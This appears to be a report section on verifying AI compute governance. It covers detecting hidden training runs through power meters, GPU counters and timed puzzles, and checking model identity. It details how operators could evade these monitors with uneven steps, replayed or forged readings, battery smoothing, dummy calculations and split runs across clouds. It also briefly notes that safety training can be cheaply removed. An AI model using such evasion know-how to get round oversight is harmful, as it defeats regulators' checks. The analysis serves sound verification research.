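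The rule works like a series of bets against the operator's honesty. The verifier starts with one pound and stakes everything on each window. If the operator is honest, *p* is equally likely to take any value between zero and one, and the average payout for each pound is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}\,dp = 1.$$

The bets are therefore fair, so a gambler has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever turning one pound into 1,000. The false-alarm rate stays below 0.1% no matter how long the verifier watches or when it stops. In 2,000 simulated days at honest facilities, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

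The test caught 68% of runs using the first version of uneven steps within an hour, and all of them within six hours. The second version was harder to catch:

| Time watched | Runs flagged, second version |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Windows from the same run resemble one another, so some runs were easy to detect in almost any window, while 15 of the 200 were flagged in 2% of windows or fewer, hardly more often than an honest facility. Some runs could therefore go undetected for a day, which would be almost impossible at a detection rate of 27% per window if the windows were independent.

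Twenty-six runs, or 13%, went undetected all day, and watching for longer would not have helped catch 25 of them. With bets of this size, the product grows in the long run only if the geometric mean of the *p*-values is below 0.25. At an honest facility it is about 0.37, so the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window. A run whose *p*-values have a geometric mean of 0.3 looks more suspicious than honest work, but its product still shrinks in the long run.

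Smaller bets would gain less from a suspicious window and lose less on an ordinary one, so they could eventually detect some of these runs, but they would take longer to detect the easy ones.

The 13% survival rate is an average over simulated runs with randomly chosen paces. Hiding worked much better at some paces than at others, so an operator who knew this could choose a better pace, and their chance of surviving a day might be well above 13%.

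The simulated training runs also began as soon as the verifier started watching. A real facility might run its chatbot honestly for months before it began to train. Each hour of honest use reduces the product to about a tenth of its previous value, so after a day the verifier would have almost nothing left to bet with. It could start again with a new pound every morning, but each new start carries a risk of a false alarm. Over a year of daily restarts, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 31% for each facility.

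The guarantee also assumes that an honest operator's windows are independent of each other. If a permitted job produced a training-like rhythm for weeks, the evidence against that operator would keep growing.

### Permitted work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating pattern of power, and training isn't the only work that produces one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar cycle:

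- a program that does all the work of training and then throws away each update
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the weights
- a repeating calculation that has nothing to do with AI
- a power controller that switches between two levels
- a chatbot whose requests arrive at regular intervals

The verifier had three classifiers, each more complex than the tracker alone. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly and labelled at least 97% of windows from each of the five loads as training.

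The simulation gave the first load exactly the same power pattern as training, so its result was inevitable. An operator hiding a training run has no reason to imitate training, so the main danger is that honest operators will be wrongly suspected of it.

Some permitted AI work could plausibly set off the alarm. Reserving some servers for processing prompts, or running a large batch of test questions overnight, can produce regular cycles in power draw. The hardware itself can also cause regular fluctuations. The A100's power-management system produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because each chip's controller runs independently, while training synchronises the chips.

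Astronomers searching for gravitational waves face similar interference and discard signals that match a catalogue of known instrument noise. A verifier could make such a catalogue for each facility, but an operator who saw it could move the training rhythm to one of the listed frequencies.

A rhythm also doesn't show how large a training run is, which matters where small runs are legal. Kimpson and colleagues found in their companion study that total energy only loosely limits the amount of hidden computation, so it doesn't establish the run's size either.

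### Training without lockstep

The GPUs in a training run don't have to wait for one another. In asynchronous training, each GPU sends its results when they are ready and continues with slightly outdated weights. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids synchronised power swings, but that earlier research found it can make the model less accurate and training less reliable. An operator might accept those drawbacks to avoid the swings.

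Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run that they call asynchronous, and their three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of its windows. But they produced it by making an ordinary rhythm drift and slip heavily, so all the simulated chips still shared one rhythm. Training on chips that worked independently would probably be harder to detect, and Kimpson and colleagues list it as outside the scope of their method.

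### Rhythms measured at real facilities

The best evidence that a meter outside a data centre can detect cycles in its power draw comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) investigated power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts that engineers noticed on a transmission line in July 2025. A nearby line had just gone out of service, so the swings first looked like a grid fault. Mishra and colleagues traced them to a data centre rated at 100 megawatts, whose power draw had been cycling about every 2.5 seconds since before the outage.

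The data centre's workload was not reported, so this isn't a confirmed detection of training. But it shows that a repeating load can remain visible on the grid after passing through a facility's power equipment.

Recordings from the same site over about a year support the decision to track a moving rhythm. The main frequency was 0.7 cycles per second in the summer of 2024, and 0.4 or 0.2 at other times. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The frequency drifted continuously in December 2024 but was steady in 2025. A verifier's threshold based on recordings of one month's honest operation might therefore be wrong for the next.

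The most common frequency at the site, 0.2 cycles per second, is below the tracker's search range. Large training runs may often be too slow for it as well. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual length of a production training step as one to ten seconds, which corresponds to 0.1 to 1 cycle per second. At an estimated 6.2 seconds per step, Llama 3.1 405B would have had a frequency of 0.16 cycles per second, about half the tracker's lower limit.

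The tracker might still find such a run, because a load that switches abruptly between high and low power also produces harmonics, which are weaker rhythms at multiples of the main frequency. If the chips calculate for 80% of each step, the second harmonic is 81% as strong as the main rhythm by Chaudhary and colleagues' formula. For a 6.2-second step, it would lie at 0.32 cycles per second, just inside the searched range. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this, because they kept the main rhythm within the range even when they moved it deliberately. They suggest extending the search to lower frequencies, which would require longer frames and make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

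Researchers will need recordings from real facilities to settle these questions, and few are public. At Chatterjee's March 2026 webinar, *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, an attendee described such recordings as "very hard to come by". Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave on the grid and found that almost all the simulations of workload-driven swings used artificial power profiles or profiles derived from software readings. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record training on many GPUs, but they don't yet have the equipment.

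## When readings are forged or power is smoothed

Irregular timing, uneven steps and dilution with inference all change what the chips do, and most of them slow the training down or waste data. An operator who controls the reporting software can avoid these losses by training normally and sending the verifier false readings. The operator could invent the readings or replay ones recorded while the same chips were serving the chatbot.

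A better classifier doesn't help against a replay. The replayed readings came from real inference, so they follow the same distribution as honest ones, and the verifier can only guess, however long it watches. Added noise usually leaves some evidence of the training in the measurements, which builds up over time, whereas a replay contains none. A corrupt reference recording is a different problem, because the readings are genuine but the verifier compares them with the wrong thing.

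A tenant normally has no access to the software that reports the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say their detection results hold against an operator only if the counters are read through a tamper-resistant path, the channel to the verifier is authenticated, and the monitoring software starts up securely.

### Protecting the counters

Anyone who can change the firmware, driver or program that records a reading can change the reading. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can directly control and reset the performance counters in existing chips. They propose "secure meters" that users could not reset. These would count arithmetic operations, use of the matrix units, and data moved to and from memory or off the chip.

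The totals would have to survive a power cut, or an operator could erase them by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow and wears out too quickly to record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the totals about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest values if the power fails.

Authentication protects the readings after they leave the chip. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier has the matching public key. For each report, the verifier sends a new random number *r*, and the chip returns its readings with a signature:

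$$\text{signature} = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(\text{readings},\ \text{time},\ r).$$

The verifier uses the public key to check that the signature matches the readings and the random number. The check fails if the operator changes a reading or replays an old report, which would contain the wrong random number.

A valid signature shows only that the component holding the key received the readings it signed. If the operator can feed false readings into that component, it will sign them too, so signatures are of little use without a protected path from the sensor. An operator who extracts the private key can also sign any readings they choose.

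Secure boot protects the monitoring program. Each program checks the signature of the next before running it, beginning with code that the operator can't alter. Without secure boot, the operator could install a detector that labels everything as inference. The verifier can reduce this risk by running the classifier on its own computer. Nine readings per GPU per second is very little data, even for 1,000 GPUs, but the operator has to let all of it leave the site.

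### What current chips provide

Some of these parts already exist. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 has keys built in at manufacture, checks that its firmware is signed before starting it, and can prove to an outside party which firmware it is running. It also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. NVIDIA developed the security features to let cloud customers protect their data. These features still need to be connected to counters that the chip's owner can't manipulate.

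Ansari says such metering still needs research and development. One proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. Another spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

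An operator with the chips in its own building can also attack them physically. O'Gara and colleagues say that the secure areas of today's chips were not designed to resist an owner with unsupervised access. A sealed enclosure would help, but it would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat and would make repairs harder. False tamper alerts could interrupt a training run, and even a low rate would matter in a cluster of thousands of chips. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors can detect tampering even if the hardware can't prevent it.

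The latest vendor announcements, including the compliance programmes NVIDIA expanded in November 2026, concern where chips are and who uses them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are in authorised places.

A chip's location is easier to check than its workload, because the speed of light limits how far a location can be faked, and no such limit applies to a reported temperature or utilisation figure. If a chip returns a signed answer within two milliseconds of a request, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying its key.

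### Testing the chip with timed puzzles

If the verifier trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU's firmware, it can give the GPU a task, then check the answer and how long it took. A chip busy with something else should take longer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues built four such tests. Each includes fresh random data so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

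In the proof-of-work test, the GPU tries random inputs to a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, until an output falls below a target. If the GPU makes *R* attempts per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{Rp}.$$

Suppose an idle GPU takes ten seconds on average to solve a puzzle. If hidden work uses a fifth of its capacity, the average rises to 12.5 seconds. But solving times vary widely by chance, and even an idle GPU would take longer than 12.5 seconds on 29% of puzzles. To detect the slowdown in 95% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the verifier would need about 420 puzzles, which would take nearly an hour and a half.

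The matrix test works similarly but uses the GPU's tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in language models. The GPU multiplies two random matrices *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns, and tries new pairs until a hash of the product *C* falls below a target. The verifier can check the product without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and tests whether

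$$A(Bv) = Cv.$$

A wrong product has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one such check, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing all five used in the experiments. The five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. But GPUs round their results, so the verifier has to allow small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

The delay test consists of steps that the GPU can't do in parallel. It starts with a number *g* and squares it *k* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number *N*:

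$$y = g^{2^k} \bmod N.$$

Each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check *y* quickly. In the main experiment, the GPU ran many chains at once, each with about a million squarings. Solving times varied much less than for proof of work, so the verifier needs fewer samples. But this test uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, so work on the tensor cores may affect it less.

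Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside language models that were answering questions. On an NVIDIA T4, a model using about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the proof-of-work puzzles moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes slowed them more. Competing models also affected the delay test. On an H100, the matrix test slowed most alongside the models that used the tensor cores most heavily.

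### Reserving the GPU's memory

The fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's 80 with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable times, about once a minute on average, it asks for a hash that depends on a new random number and on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra time is roughly

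$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B},$$

where *S* is the amount of data it has to fetch and *B* is the speed of the connection. Across 550 measurements, the gap between data on the GPU and data on the host exceeded 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. They remained so when the verifier tested the GPU over a network. When a model with 72 billion weights ran on the same GPU, it pushed some of the reserved data out to the host, and the answers became visibly slower.

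The test restricts training more than it detects it. Reserving 60 gigabytes leaves 20, which is enough to run inference on the earlier model with 7 billion weights, since that needs 14 gigabytes plus a modest cache. Full training needs 112 gigabytes and would not fit. LoRA fine-tuning needs about 15 gigabytes plus intermediate results, so a small run might fit. An operator could also free another 6 gigabytes by moving only a tenth of the reserved data. By the formula, this would shrink the gap to about 35 milliseconds, which could be hard to notice over a busy network.

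Over ten minutes, the three computing tests noticeably raised power use and slowed the language models, because they ran continuously. The memory test barely affected power use or speed, but losing three-quarters of a GPU's memory is a serious drawback for a company that wants to serve large models.

### What the timed tests miss

Monfared and colleagues ran all their competing workloads as inference, so their experiments don't show that any of the tests can tell training from inference. The tests detect whether something is using the chip, and in the hall of 1,000 GPUs, the permitted chatbot would slow the puzzles too. The tests would be more useful if the company had declared that 500 of the GPUs were switched off or idle at night, because any regular slowdown would then contradict the declaration.

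Monfared and colleagues also didn't set alarm thresholds or measure false-alarm or detection rates. Their tests don't include an operator who pauses the hidden work whenever a puzzle arrives. Sending puzzles continuously would leave the operator no time to resume that work, but it would use a lot of electricity. Pausing helps less against the memory test, because the operator would first have to bring the reserved data back to the GPU.

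An operator could also have a different GPU answer the verifier. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the GPU from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but these differences reveal only which model it is, and the paper accepts another GPU of the same model doing the work. A company with a few idle H100s could then use them to answer for busy ones. The verifier could respond by testing all 1,000 GPUs at once, or by giving each one different data to store, so that every busy chip would need a separate chip to answer for it. Neither method would catch an operator with enough undeclared chips to do this.

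### Batteries between the chips and the meter

A power meter that belongs to the verifier avoids forged counters, but the operator still controls the wiring between the meter and the chips. The operator could install a battery or capacitors that supply power while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. The meter would then show a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove the rhythm of training from the readings without slowing the training, but they did not simulate it.

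The store can be surprisingly small. Suppose the chips' power falls by Δ during communication, and each step lasts *T* seconds, of which the chips spend a fraction ρ computing. To keep the total constant, the store has to supply and then recover

$$E = \Delta\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,T.$$

If 1,000 GPUs draw 700 watts each while computing and 30% less while communicating, Δ is 210 kilowatts. With one-second steps and 70% of the time spent computing, *E* is 44 kilojoules, or about 12 watt-hours, less than an ordinary laptop battery holds. Moving that energy fast enough is harder than storing it. The store has to supply 63 kilowatts while the GPUs compute and absorb 147 kilowatts while they communicate, and it has to do this 86,400 times a day.

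The operator therefore needs powerful electronics and must accept wear and lost energy. Losing a tenth of the stored energy in each cycle would waste about 4.4 kilowatts, or 0.7% of the hall's load. That overhead is far smaller than the 93% of extra data that the best timing disguise needed in the simulations. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that supercapacitors tolerate very frequent charging with little degradation, although they can't provide minutes of backup power as batteries can.

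Smoothing power well with batteries is still an open control problem, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) adds that operators also want their batteries for backup power and grid services. It proposes delaying some jobs slightly so that their power swings partly cancel. This needs no extra storage, but it doesn't help a site with only one large run.

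Weaker fluctuations don't necessarily defeat the tracker either. It compares each frequency with the others in the same recording, so smoothing that shrinks them all equally doesn't change the contrast until the rhythm is weaker than the meter's noise or the fluctuations of other equipment. Kimpson and colleagues tested detection only with a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm removed, so it is unknown how well detection would work under broader smoothing.

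### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Many honest operators will want to smooth their power. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) explains that synchronised training can excite a power grid's natural frequencies and threaten its stability. According to *EasyRider* (2026), authorities have already refused some new data centres because of such instability. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites connection requirements that would limit how much a site's demand may oscillate. A battery at a data centre is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and a grid operator's rules could require a company to remove the oscillations that a treaty inspector wants to measure.

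*EasyRider* describes a power supply for a whole rack of servers. In its prototype, the rack's power use drops rapidly by 80%, but the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. The design needs no changes to the AI software, the models or the GPU firmware.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths power without energy storage by filling the communication gaps with dummy calculations. It reports that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a region-scale cluster. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, filling the gaps did not hide the rhythm of training from the tracker. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because pulses too small to trouble the grid may still leave a faint rhythm. Nobody has run the tracker on recordings from a site with this software.

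A verifier can answer a battery by moving its meter. On the chip side of the store, the load hasn't yet been smoothed. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the store itself, because the power flowing out of it must make up the difference between what the chips use and what the grid supplies:

$$P_{\text{store}}(t) = P_{\text{chips}}(t) - P_{\text{grid}}(t).$$

If an energy store keeps the grid supply flat, the store's own power must contain all the variation in the computers' power draw. One extra meter may be enough to measure it if the store is a single large battery. If every rack has its own store, as with *EasyRider*, inspectors need meters inside the racks and must install and protect more of them.

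Moving the meter doesn't help against dummy calculations, because they make the chips themselves draw steady power. A verifier would have to look for some other difference between dummy work and inference, perhaps in memory use or in the fast ripple that a coil records.

### Trust, access and confidentiality

| Measurement | What the verifier has to trust | Access it needs | What it could reveal |
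|---|---|---|---|
| GPU counters | The chip's firmware, keys and physical security | A data feed from every GPU | Memory use and demand over time |
| Timed tests | That the declared GPU gave the answer | Permission to run tasks and reserve memory | How busy each GPU is |
| Coil on a supply cable | That nobody has tampered with the coil or recorder | The inside of each monitored server | Possibly the structure of the model |
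| Power meter | The meter and the plan of the site's wiring and batteries | The site's supply, or each rack | The site's activity over time |

The four measurements differ in how much an observer could learn about a company's models. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study that recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A company might therefore object more to a coil recorded at high speed than to counters read once a second. Recording the coil's signal more slowly might ease that concern, and in the experiments on an H200 it reduced accuracy only slightly.

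O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up an AI race if companies learn of their rivals' advances, or merely fear that rivals are learning of theirs. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security kept it from wide use. Among other measures, they suggest enforcing the rules on the chip itself, so that less information has to leave the site. A workload monitor could do this by running its classifier on site and reporting only the result. That would protect the company's data, but the verifier would depend even more on secure start-up, because it could no longer check the result against the readings.

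Combining measurements makes forgery harder. Suppose half of the 1,000 GPUs are training at 600 watts each while their counters replay chatbot readings of 400 watts. The reported total would be 100 kilowatts too low, and a meter on the chips' supply could reveal the gap. To hide it, the operator would have to find recordings whose combined power matched the real load second by second. If the site has a battery, the verifier also needs to meter it, or the operator could use it to cover the difference.

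## What an alarm can show about permission

Suppose the readings from the hall of 1,000 GPUs are genuine and the detector correctly finds that 500 of the chips spent last night training a model. Telemetry can identify the training, but whether it was authorised depends on the rules and on what the company declared. If the company holds a permit for fine-tuning, the training may have been lawful, but if it declared that the chips would only serve the chatbot, the same readings contradict that declaration.

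### Training under a ban and under a permit

A ban on all training is the easiest rule to check, because any training breaks it. But the regulator still has to define training. Some of the runs that Kimpson recorded as training calculated every update and then discarded it. The chip does much the same work in such a run, but the model never changes. Engineers might do this to test hardware, and researchers calculate gradients without updating the model to study which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. If the ban exempts these uses, an alarm isn't enough to establish a violation.

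Many rules would allow some fine-tuning. Suppose the company has a permit to fine-tune its chatbot on customer-service conversations for two hours a night. The regulator learns nothing from an alarm during those two hours, but an alarm that lasts ten hours shows that something is wrong. But the regulator can't tell from telemetry which examples the company used. Two runs with the same model, settings and number of tokens do essentially the same arithmetic, whether the examples teach the model to handle refunds or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

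Even very small runs can therefore matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites research showing that removing the safety training from a model with public weights can be easy and cheap, and lists this as a case its own method would miss. Fine-tuning the earlier 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 could do in under 20 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. The draft treaty leaves runs below 10^22 operations alone, and this run is about 24,000 times smaller than that limit.

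### Reinforcement learning combines training and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers are training data, and producing them is ordinary inference.

If the chips train once on every token they generate, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic (2*N* operations per token, against 6*N* for training). It can still take most of the time, because the chips often wait for data from memory. If they complete a fifth as many operations per second during generation as during training, generation takes 10 units of time for every 6 of training, or 63% of the run. If the developer also discards three-quarters of the answers before training, generation takes 87%.

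A detector could therefore correctly label most windows of a training run as inference. In the closest test so far, Kimpson's monitor detected every episode of training that alternated with inference. This is encouraging for a verifier because reinforcement learning often alternates in a similar way. But neither Kimpson nor Rahman and Tajdari tested reinforcement learning itself, where training and inference are part of the same job.

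Developers can also put the two activities on different chips, with one group of GPUs generating answers while another updates the weights. The first group runs only inference, so even a perfect detector would raise no alarm there. The main sign of a connection is the traffic between the groups, with answers going one way and new weights coming back. For the model with 7 billion weights, each refresh sends about 14 gigabytes to every copy. A GPU's counters might register this as a burst of data from the host, but they don't show where the host got the data.

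The rule has to specify whether generating answers for training counts as training. If generation doesn't count, a company could do most of a reinforcement-learning run on chips licensed only for inference. If it does count, an ordinary chatbot becomes part of a training run whenever the company trains on its answers. The choice also affects limits on the size of training runs. In the example with discarded answers, counting generation would more than double the run's size.

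### How much computation a power reading could hide

To enforce a size limit, a verifier has to know how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could be consistent with a power reading, as a share of the machine's capacity. Their worst case of 116% comes from two limits, one on energy and one on time.

Suppose the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity. It could plausibly cost *r*<sub>high</sub> joules per operation but actually costs *r*<sub>low</sub>, which leaves energy for hidden operations at *r*<sub>hidden</sub> each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power and other overheads frees a further *u* joules per operation of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

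$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + u}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right].$$

Here γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format divided by the speed of the declared format. It is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit ones.

On the A100, the two energy figures for declared work differed by 1.09 picojoules per operation, *u* was about 0.13, and the hidden operation that needed the least energy used 0.51. If declared work uses 42% of the capacity, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16, and the time limit is also 1.16 (0.58 × 2). The operator has less spare energy if declared work uses less of the capacity, and less spare time if it uses more.

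A verifier can tighten the energy limit by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. When Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the two machines would still differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation, the worst case fell to 34%. But this works only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed, because faster clocks need higher voltages and therefore more energy per operation. Without that information, the worst case stays at about 100%. The researchers know of no ready-to-use method for observing the clock speed.

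These figures assume that the hidden operations multiply 8-bit zeros, which takes few resources but is useless. A company secretly training a large model would probably use 16-bit numbers. For 16-bit hidden work, the worst case is 66% without re-running the declared work and 23% with re-running it, if the clock is known. The much lower figure of 5.9% requires further restrictions, including that each hidden operation takes about five times the resources of multiplying zeros. That ratio comes from two configurations of a real language model's layers.

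At full speed, 1,000 A100s can do about 2.7 × 10^22 operations a day with 16-bit numbers. If the operator could hide 66% of that, it would reach the draft treaty's upper threshold of 10^24 operations in 56 days. If it could hide 23%, it would need 161 days. Even at 23%, it would reach the lower threshold of 10^22, above which a run needs approval, in less than two days. A power reading could therefore delay a large hidden run but would do little to enforce the lower threshold.

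These times come from applying the limit for one GPU to all 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues did not derive a limit for a whole facility, where the operator also chooses how to divide the work between chips, and cooling and power conversion add more uncertainty.

### Runs split between cloud companies

A tenant can stay below a size limit by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid money-laundering reports. The tenant could train at one company after another, moving the partly trained weights each time, or train at several at once and exchange updates between them.

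Under their proposal, each cloud company compares every job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two of them counts as potential training. For each customer, the method then adds up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another, along with those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined size or speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

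The thresholds for single jobs have to be much lower than the legal limit, or the parts of a split run would go undetected. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. They would set the speed threshold so that a run slow enough to avoid it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. A run of 10^26 operations over three years averages about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s.

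This would flag a lot of inference. A hall of 1,000 H100s has the capacity for 10^24 operations in less than 12 days, so a chatbot running there would soon count as possible training. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they expect that few companies will be able to afford frontier training. But large chatbots need far more than 1,000 chips, so in practice each cloud company would also need a classifier that can tell ordinary inference from training. Rahman and Tajdari present their detector as a way to do this.

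Each cloud company would have to record the type and number of chips in a job, how long it ran, its memory use, and its traffic between machines and over the internet. It would also have to verify customers' identities and report large jobs in a form that lets a regulator match them with other companies' reports. The method adds up jobs by customer, so a developer could defeat it with two front companies unless the identity checks uncovered their common owner. Ansari considers such checks straightforward within one cloud company but harder to coordinate between several. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten companies to be able to host frontier training, which would make coordination easier, but those companies may be in countries that don't cooperate.

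Parts of a run that train at the same time also have to exchange data. At every step, ordinary training exchanges roughly as much data as the model contains. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced this 500-fold for models with up to a billion weights. With the same reduction, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would still send about 810 gigabytes every 52 minutes, assuming two bytes per weight and 6.2 seconds per step. A cloud company could easily notice such large, regular transfers.

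The method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication. For example, a developer might train several specialised sub-models independently and combine them at the end. Seferis and Fist mention research that did this on a smaller scale, but they knew of no test at the frontier.

### Inference with the wrong model or for the wrong purpose

A company can also break a rule by running a model it hasn't declared, even if it trains nothing. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a running model using GPU counters that record how many operations each small program on the chip performs and how much data it loads.

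A verifier can work out the size of each layer from such counts, and the number of layers from how often the counts repeat. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so it does about 34 million operations per token and, at two bytes per weight, loads about 34 megabytes of weights.

The check searches for a model that would fit the counter readings but contradict the company's claim. Suppose the real model has 8 billion weights. If the company claims at least 6 billion, no model smaller than that should fit, so the claim passes. If it claims at least 10 billion, the claim fails because the real model fits and is smaller than claimed. The code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests with claims at 75% and 125% of the true size. A minimum size protects customers who suspect they are paying for a large model and getting a small one, while a regulator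 would care more about a maximum. The repository also includes an attack in which the operator splits layers into smaller multiplications to make a model look smaller.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave used 24 counters to identify inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. They describe the task as telling families of inference apart, but the repository tests claims about model size, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often an operator could lie about size undetected. Wave reads the counters with a profiling tool that Rahman and Tajdari consider too inefficient to run continuously, because it increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

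A verifier could still make spot checks. Profiling one in 10,000 answers of similar length would add at most about 0.5% to the total running time. The checks would work only if the operator could not predict which answers the verifier would profile. Otherwise, it could use the declared model only for those.

Even a perfect size check can't identify a model, because a fully fine-tuned copy has the same layers as the original. The verifier has to examine the answers as well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking them on a separate server. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the method accounts for the random seed and estimates how likely the declared model was to produce each reported token. The method is meant to stop thieves from hiding stolen weights in a chatbot's answers, but a different model's answers should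 often look unlikely too.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the method limited thieves to hiding data in less than 0.5% of the information in the answers. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. These results concern theft, so a verifier looking for an undeclared model would need separate tests, especially for lightly fine-tuned copies.

No resource measurement reveals the purpose of a request. If a doctor and a poisoner ask a chatbot the same question about a toxin, the chips do the same work. The same is true when one company uses a permitted model to write accounting software and another uses it for forbidden AI research. A verifier would need to see the conversations or rely on the company to check them, and even the text may not show what the user intends.

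### From 881,000 flags to a few inspections

Suppose treaty inspectors monitor 10,000 GPUs, none of which is training. Each produces 2,880 thirty-second windows a day. With the false-alarm rate of 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the number of flagged windows per day is

$$10{,}000 \times 2{,}880 \times 0.0306 \approx 881{,}000.$$

That is about ten every second, so a flag on a single window can't be a reason to start an inspection.

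Inspectors can start by checking whether a GPU's flags persist. If errors fell at random, Kimpson's monitor, with its three-in-five rule, would still leave about 7,900 qualifying sets of windows a day, but counting each GPU's flags over a whole day would easily separate a GPU used for training all day from one used honestly.

But the errors could all come from permitted workloads that always look like training. The detector would then flag the same 306 of the 10,000 GPUs in every window, however long inspectors waited. Longer windows helped only a little in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, which suggests that this may be closer to what happens in practice. A rule based on persistence also gives operators a reason to move hidden training from one GPU to another, so inspectors should add up flags across each owner's chips as well.

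A second sensor can narrow the list. If it wrongly flagged 5% of those 306 GPUs, only about 15 would remain. However, two sensors can make the same mistake. In the simulated data centre, all three classifiers labelled permitted loads with a regular rhythm as training, and such a load might also look like training in the GPU's counters. Inspectors would therefore learn more by measuring something different, such as whether the GPU is exchanging data with others in the way that training requires.

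For the GPUs that remain, inspectors can ask the operator what was running and repeat the work on their own machine. If the permitted job produces the same readings, they have an innocent explanation and can add the job to the recordings used for a signature check. They still have to confirm that the operator ran the job, for instance by comparing its outputs. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter alone can't show this.

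Inspectors can also pick jobs at random and re-run them. If an operator has lied about 1% of the jobs in its log, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. Jobs missing from the log would never be picked, so the log has to account for all of the chips' time. A mismatch between a re-run and the log doesn't prove cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that its method also flags ordinary bugs.

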